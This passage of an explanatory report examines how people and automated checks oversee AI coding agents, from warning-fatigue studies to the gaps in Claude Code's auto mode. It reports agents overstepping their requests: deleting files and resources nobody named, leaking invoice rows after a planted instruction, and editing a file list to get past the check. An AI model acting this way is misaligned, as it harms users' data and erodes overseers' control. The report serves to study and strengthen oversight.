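Software asked people to approve risky steps long before AI agents existed, and their responses varied widely. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during ordinary browsing. Users went ahead after 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing sites, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They went ahead more often when the browser could not verify a site's identity, after 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

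People can therefore take warnings seriously, at least when the warnings are usually right. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms. But identity warnings often appear because a harmless site is badly configured, so a user who ignores one may be making a reasonable guess.

The identity warnings also showed signs of fatigue. In Chrome, users continued past 82% of the most common kind, which made up 56% of the total, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which made up 18%. They also dismissed the common kind faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue, although an expired certificate may also surprise people more because the site used to work.

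Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues had earlier studied phone permissions in *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android showed users a list of the permissions an app requested before they installed it. Egelman (2012) reported in a presentation that, in the laboratory part of the study, only 17% of participants looked at the list during installation, and 42% did not know that permissions existed. Most participants therefore installed the app without weighing the permissions it requested.

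Doctors face a similar stream of prompts from software that alerts them when drugs they prescribe may interact, and they can override these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors and other clinicians override 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%, so the overall override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians are making good decisions.

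Medical researchers have had trouble defining alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explained how to tell whether it was present. They point out that clinicians with alert fatigue would be expected to override all kinds of alert at similar rates. If clinicians override some kinds much more than others, they may be misjudging those alerts, and clearer wording might help more than reducing the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

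### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate may mean that users aren't checking what they approve, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, one of which would do serious damage. A careful user rejects that action and 29 others that are merely unhelpful. A careless user rejects 30 unhelpful actions and approves the damaging one. Both approve 97% of the actions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about medical alerts, since an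 override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people will disagree with the agent when they have something they can judge. It is weaker evidence that they neglect the individual requests, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach. Once they have agreed on a plan, most of the commands needed to carry it out should be acceptable.

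The 97% figure combines every kind of request. By Ray and colleagues' reasoning, comparing approval rates for different kinds of command would be more useful. If users approved permanent deletions as readily as running a test, fatigue would be a likely explanation. The 97% figure also leaves out people who never see a prompt, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

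People who approve more actions do not always supervise less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that, compared with other users, experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That works for mistakes that develop gradually, but not for a single command that deletes a database in seconds.

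Repeated approval does not necessarily mean that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore learn to approve whatever the user was too busy to read. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies a request, so a user who rejects one command may have to recognize the same mistake in the next.

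### The test with 1,053 people

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of approval rates by planting an action that people should reject. Anthropic did this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person.

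The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 cases (13.6%). The check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
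| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check for every command would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than with the check alone, but 76 points more than with the tester alone.

The table also suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, or six of 116. At the higher rate, they would have stopped about 17 of the 116. A second reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's, so any overlap reduces the benefit of using both. The size of this effect is uncertain because testers stopped only six of the commands that the check allowed.

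People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check stopped about the same share throughout, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognize.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may also partly reflect who has long sessions. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people, not within one person as they tire. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading will probably reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who studies each one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone equally long sessions and randomize when the dangerous command appears.

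Fatigue does not explain most of the errors, even if it explains the whole decline. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before that session could have tired them much. Some may have been in the habit of clicking through prompts in their own work. Others may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test system. Fewer prompts would probably help, but these results give no reason to expect that people would then be reliable.

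### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default for many customers, so it had an interest in showing that the check does better than people. The numbers could still be right, and the gap is too large for a small flaw in the method to explain. But Anthropic chose what to measure, and no one without a stake in the answer has yet repeated the study.

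The testers also had little to lose, since they were not protecting their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. Akhawe and Felt describe two earlier laboratory studies that show this can matter. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through browser warnings, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the other, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords. People working on their own systems would probably stop more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, but this evidence doesn't show how many more.

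The study's task may also have been easier than real review, because the dangerous command replaced an unrelated one and may have looked out of place. Mistakes caused by faulty delegation often look like part of the job, as deleting .env.old would in the messy folder. Someone who misses an obviously destructive command is unlikely to catch that deletion.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who rejected every request would score 100%, but the agent would get nothing done. A fair comparison would include how many harmless commands the people and the check each stopped, which Anthropic does not report for this study.

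Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense if someone who reviews a few important changes pays much more attention than someone who approves commands all day. The study did not test this, as it measured only routine review. The 89.6% figure for the check and the person together also depends on the person reviewing as the testers did.

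### Missing a mistake and feeling sure

A smaller experiment shows what goes wrong when people do try to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. In two others, its code had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, its code had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the tests. Participants had to pass the tests before submitting their work, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

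One task involved adding up what gym members owed. The agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Running the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect, which came with no signal that anything was wrong, in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They readily noticed visible defects, but a detection rate for those would mean little, because a comment beside the failed tests described the problem and nobody could move on until the tests passed. Confirmation prompts usually don't give reviewers a signal either, since a routine command and a disastrous one can appear in the same box with the same buttons.

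People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect. Asking a reviewer "are you sure?" would therefore have caught few of these errors. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't.

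Participants had done some checking in most of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond running the required tests. But in 23 of these, their only extra checks were general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those the result exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not recognize what it meant.

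Automation bias explains this better than approval fatigue does, especially for participants who took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Fatigue cannot explain much of it, because participants reviewed only six pieces of work and did better in the second half of the session. Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers fixing 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and beginners 16.7%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

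Careful review also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, but the difference may help explain why people under pressure skip careful review. In interviews with 12 other users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people check less when they are in a hurry, when little is at stake and when the agent has done well so far. One interviewee described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

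Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible one. When a correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the difference as suggestive. It would fit with automation bias, since one success could be enough to restore a user's trust.

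The experiment concerned finished code rather than permission to act, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Still, people would probably not judge an action better from a one-line command than they judged code that they could read, run and ask about. Reviewing finished work also can't replace reviewing actions because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could delete a database to make its code run, and the code could still look perfect.

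### What oversight rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026 to extend the deadlines for high-risk systems, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. "High-risk" covers particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's credit. An agent that screens job applications could fall under Article 14, but one that tidies a folder normally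 would not.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organizations make people meaningfully accountable for their agents, partly by defining significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions.

Neither document sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. An organization could add a confirmation prompt, warn its staff about automation bias and still have reviewers who approve nearly every dangerous command. Awareness of the problem alone may not change this. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their work had performed after the first three tasks. In the second round, participants' confidence matched their results no better, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice and the suspicion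 that the tasks contained traps may each account for some of that improvement.

An organization that relies on approvals could measure how well they work as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing staff a dangerous command that will not run and counting how many people reject it. Reviewers who learned that they had approved one would at least have a concrete reason to read the next prompt. The tests would have to be rare, because each one adds to the number of prompts staff must review.

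## What a confirmation prompt should show, and when it should appear

In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was visible on screen. Real prompts often show reviewers less information. A better prompt could supply the missing facts, and better timing could save reviewers' attention for the actions that need it. Experiments give some support to both ideas, but one clearer design also made people more confident in their mistakes.

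### What the command leaves out

Some of the incident reports showed that the text of a command may not reveal its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the next step looks fine. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

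The user has approved both the recipient and the tool, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to remember the original restriction and know what went into the file. In this example the agent copied the rows because someone planted an instruction in a supplier's note, but an agent could make the same mistake by accidentally attaching its full working spreadsheet instead of the totals.

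### Four prompts compared

Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers this history helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. For the invoices, it stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind the statement but still had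 to decide for themselves whether the action broke the rule.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Linked statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

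Adding information accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points of improvement between the first design and the last. The benefit of reorganizing that information is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the researchers estimate that the linked statement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the linked statement. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each design.

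The more detailed prompts also led people to reject more legitimate requests, which would matter more in practice than in the study. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and reviewers behave as they did here. Replacing the short description with the linked statement would stop about three more harmful actions, but it would also block about 58 more harmless ones and add more than four hours of reading. Reviewers who rarely saw harmful requests would probably also become less watchful, which could reduce the benefit further. Detailed prompts are therefore easier to justify for a few consequential actions than for every command.

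The linked statement is only as accurate as the software that writes it. In the experiment the statements were correct, but a working system has to trace where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this from recorded actions, without relying on the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and 86.2% of those that depended on earlier steps. When part of the record was missing, the second figure fell to 63.8%. A reviewer who trusts the statement might approve a violation that the monitor missed.

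### Honest overreach

All the unsafe requests in that study came from planted attacks, so applying its results to honest mistakes is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the invoices, because the reviewer needs the same facts whatever led the agent to copy the rows. It is weaker when the user never stated a rule, because the prompt then has no restriction to show beside the action.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a situation closer to faulty delegation. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and no attacker was involved. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount.

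The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved the seven extra ones 40.3% of the time. Thirty approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Some approvals may have been sensible, because a user can welcome help they didn't request, and no real files were at risk. Even so, 12 people approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, although the prompt was easy to understand.

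### When a clearer explanation adds false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent's work after it finishes. Its three studies used a web-browsing agent that records its steps and screenshots, and each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants found the record long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find.

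The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between designs. The flowchart may have done badly because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong date or price, and people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

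The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the original record. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the small gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

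The green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is still a good reason to build prompts from what the harness has recorded and to be wary of reassuring symbols. The list of assumptions seems more useful, because participants valued it and it can show where the agent filled a gap in the instruction.

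### A model of when to check

A person can also check an agent's progress at intervals. Checking after every step wastes time if the agent is usually right, while checking only at the end may mean redoing the whole task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time.

They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from that point. The model adds up these times. Let i be the last step the user confirmed and j the step at which they will check next. The expected time to finish is

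T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × R(j) + sum over each step m from i + 1 to j of P(first error at m) × (D + F + W + R(m − 1))

C is the time needed to check step j, and R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. If the first error was at step m, the user spends D finding it and F explaining the fix, then waits W while the agent redoes steps m to j. If every step has the same chance q of being right, the chance of no error is q raised to the number of steps since the last check. The program works backward from the end of the task and, for each position, chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest total expected time.

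One of the study's tasks was an eight-step shopping trip in which each step took about 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at the first step and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 160 seconds of work. With a check after the second step, it redoes 40 seconds. The best spacing between checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a 16-step image-editing task, the study's model places a check after nearly every step when each step has a 70% chance of being right, but only at the end when each has a 99% chance.

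Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. People took 13.5% less time with the model's checkpoints than when they checked only at the end (229 seconds on average, compared with 265). The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

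These results support early checks on long tasks, but they don't show when to ask permission for a dangerous action. The model assumes that a user who checks will find any error and that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. It also measures only time. The model includes fewer checks as an agent becomes more reliable, even if one of the remaining errors would permanently delete a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

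### At the plan, at each step or before the final commit

A confirmation prompt can appear before the work starts, before a particular action, or before the agent's finished changes take effect. When it appears later, people have more information to decide with but can prevent less.

| When the person reviews | What they can know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| At the plan | The agent's reading of the goal and its intended steps | The whole task, including a wrong approach |
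| Before each action | The exact command and object, and what has happened so far | That action and everything after it |
| Before the final commit | All the changes together | Any change the system has held back, but not an email already sent |

Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misread goal, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. If the agent proposes to "delete unneeded files", the user can reply that they wanted the files sorted into folders. But if the agent writes the plan before opening the folder, the plan can't name specific files, such as .env.old.

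*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its individual actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. In one task, the original plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded at this task without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% succeeded with editing. People also damaged correct plans. In one such task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

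In another task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could correct individual actions, while editing the plan did not help. More generally, of 717 attempts that started from a high-quality plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result. Current agents would carry out these tasks more reliably, but a user who approves a plan still can't tell from it which file or booking the agent will choose.

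Reviewing each action solves that problem but interrupts the user many times. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that watching the agent continuously helped people avoid manipulative websites but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Most designs therefore interrupt only for certain actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirming a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. Users seem to want something similar. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants who wanted no interruptions during a file search still wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. Nearly all of them disliked an agent that sent the email without showing them first.

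Removing routine prompts may not be enough to make people careful with the rest. Yan had a second group of 44 people decide on only ten actions, after a model approved eight routine ones for them. They approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the request, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A day of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue, so the benefit of fewer prompts could be larger in long sessions.

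A third group of 35 people set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts appeared, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because this group saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". Still, the approval rate suggests that "ask" is less cautious than it sounds, since it only postpones the decision. In this study, "never" would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without affecting the assigned tasks, but only ten people chose it.

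A product also may not ask for confirmation when its settings suggest it will. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser.

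Reviewing all the changes before the final commit lets people see the combined result, if the system can keep those changes apart from the real data until then. This works for edits to a folder, but the user has to approve a payment or an email before it goes out. The three kinds of review can also be combined. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked and reviewing the result. For the messy folder, a user might agree on a plan once, let the agent move files freely, and approve any permanent deletion separately.

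### One deletion, before and after

Suppose the agent tidying the folder wants to delete .env.old. A typical prompt would look like this:

> Allow this command?
>
> rm .env.old
>
> Approve / Reject

The user has to know that "rm" deletes a file, that it bypasses the recycle bin, and what .env.old contains. A more informative prompt would supply those facts:

> Permanently delete .env.old?
>
> **You asked:** "Tidy up this folder."
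>
> **File:** .env.old, in the folder "shop-website". It appears to contain passwords or access keys.
>
> **Effect:** Erases the file without moving it to the recycle bin. Any passwords stored only here will be lost.
>
> **Recovery:** No copy found in version control or in this computer's backups. Other backups not checked.
>
> Keep the file / Move it to the recycle bin / Delete permanently

Seeing the user's own words lets the reviewer compare the action with the request and notice that the user asked the agent to "tidy up" and did not mention passwords. Hossain and colleagues found that the user's stated rules also helped their monitor. Without them, it caught 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and raised more false alarms.

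The harness should fill in the file, effect and recovery lines from its own checks, because an agent that has mistaken .env.old for clutter would probably describe it as clutter. If those checks find no copy of the file, the recovery line should read "no copy found" rather than "no copy exists", since a copy may exist somewhere the harness didn't check. If the agent changes the command after the user approves it, the harness should prompt the user again.

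The middle option lets the tidying continue without risking the file. Several people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed wanted a choice beyond accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. Some products already offer one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes its details before it runs.

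Nobody has tested this exact prompt. Reading it might take half a minute, which is reasonable for a file of passwords but not for scratch.tmp. Some people would still approve it, just as 12 of 34 approved when Yan's simulated assistant asked to delete the timesheet permanently.

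## Letting an automated check decide which actions proceed

Detailed prompts for every action would take too long to read, so several developers now leave routine decisions to an automated check by a model. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, this kind of model stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic introduced its version of the check, called auto mode, in Claude Code in March 2026.

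### How auto mode reviews an action

Most actions never reach the check. The harness runs actions that only read or search, and file edits inside the project folder, without a check. Anthropic considers those edits safe enough because users can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the check. If an agent used its editing tool to erase half a syllabus in the project folder, the edit would go unchecked, and version control would help only if the professor had set it up.

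The check has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict decides whether the action proceeds. This reserves the slower reasoning for doubtful cases.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, where users keep standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain text planted by an attacker. Including this material also made the model worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things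 that users had plainly asked for.

In the folder example, the check would receive "tidy up this folder" and a delete command with three file names, but not the folder listing or anything the agent had read in .env.old. If an agent cancels "job abc123", nothing the check receives shows whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the harness uses git to find out whether there is any and passes the result to the check.

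The default rules are meant to block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass other people's review. The current list of blocked actions includes permanently destroying files that existed before the session, so the rules would probably protect .env.old. The list also includes deleting a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, though the agent was running in Cursor.

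### What counts as the user's permission

An action that matches a block rule can still go ahead if the user authorized it. Anthropic instructs the check to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a change because it's a question.

To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough without naming the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as those on sending secrets to outsiders, stay in place whatever the user says.

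The check also enforces limits the user states. If the user says "don't push", it should block pushes it would otherwise allow. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose the limit in a long session, as the OpenClaw email agent did. For a limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness applies in every mode.

Because the check relies heavily on the user's words, it offers little protection when those words are wrong. *Ajar* (2026), a test of five defenses for agents, instructed Claude Code to make particular calls. Auto mode rejected some when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers normally write, but allowed all of them when the instruction was in the user's message. A user who had forgotten what .env.old contains and asked the agent to delete it by name would probably lose the file.

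### What happens after a block

The harness gives the agent a reason for the block, often just the name of the rule, and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the decision. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return until the user approves an action. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally shut down at that point, but it now skips the action and lets the agent continue.

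Auto mode also weakens another safeguard, clarifying questions, because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking them unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. The check may still catch a dangerous guess, but it will let through a wrong guess that breaks no rule, which a question might have prevented. Someone who wants the agent to ask should say so in the instruction.

### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

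In its March post, Anthropic reported results for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' everyday tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

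The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also reverses some correct blocks.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to faulty delegation and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterward, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

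In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge code changes) as permission to force-push, or assume that approval of an earlier action covered a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

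When dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate means that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The check would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. These false alarms are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after each. But when most blocks are mistakes, the number of blocks is a poor measure of success. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. We can't tell whether it is without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

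### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 32 wordings for each of four tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The wordings vary in how specific they are, how many objects they cover and how much is at stake. One request is to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds someone else's similarly named job. For every request, the researchers listed in advance which objects the agent was allowed to change and which it had to leave alone.

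Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the 128 requests in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second Claude model judged each action against the lists. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorized | Of these, allowed | Authorized | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the check | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
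| File edits that skipped the check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions skipped the check because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. For example, when it couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. In the benchmark, that list stands in for the storage. Editing a list wouldn't delete anything from most real storage services, but some teams run live systems from files in their projects.

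Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request named a single object and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. A command that deletes one branch looks routine when the check has no information about who owns the branch. The check was stricter but not much more accurate when the request concerned a production or shared system. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

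The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no check, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Each task ran only once in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work and were conspicuous enough for someone to notice. AmPermBench puts permitted and forbidden objects side by side, often with names that differ by a few characters, and it counts edits that the check never reviews. Together, the figures suggest that the check is much better at catching an obviously drastic action than a routine action on the wrong object, though neither gives the miss rate for everyday use. The benchmark results describe the April version of the check. Anthropic has since changed the default checking model from Sonnet 4.6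 to Sonnet 5 and added rules, including one against changes on a shared cluster that go beyond the job the user named.

### Comparing flagged sessions

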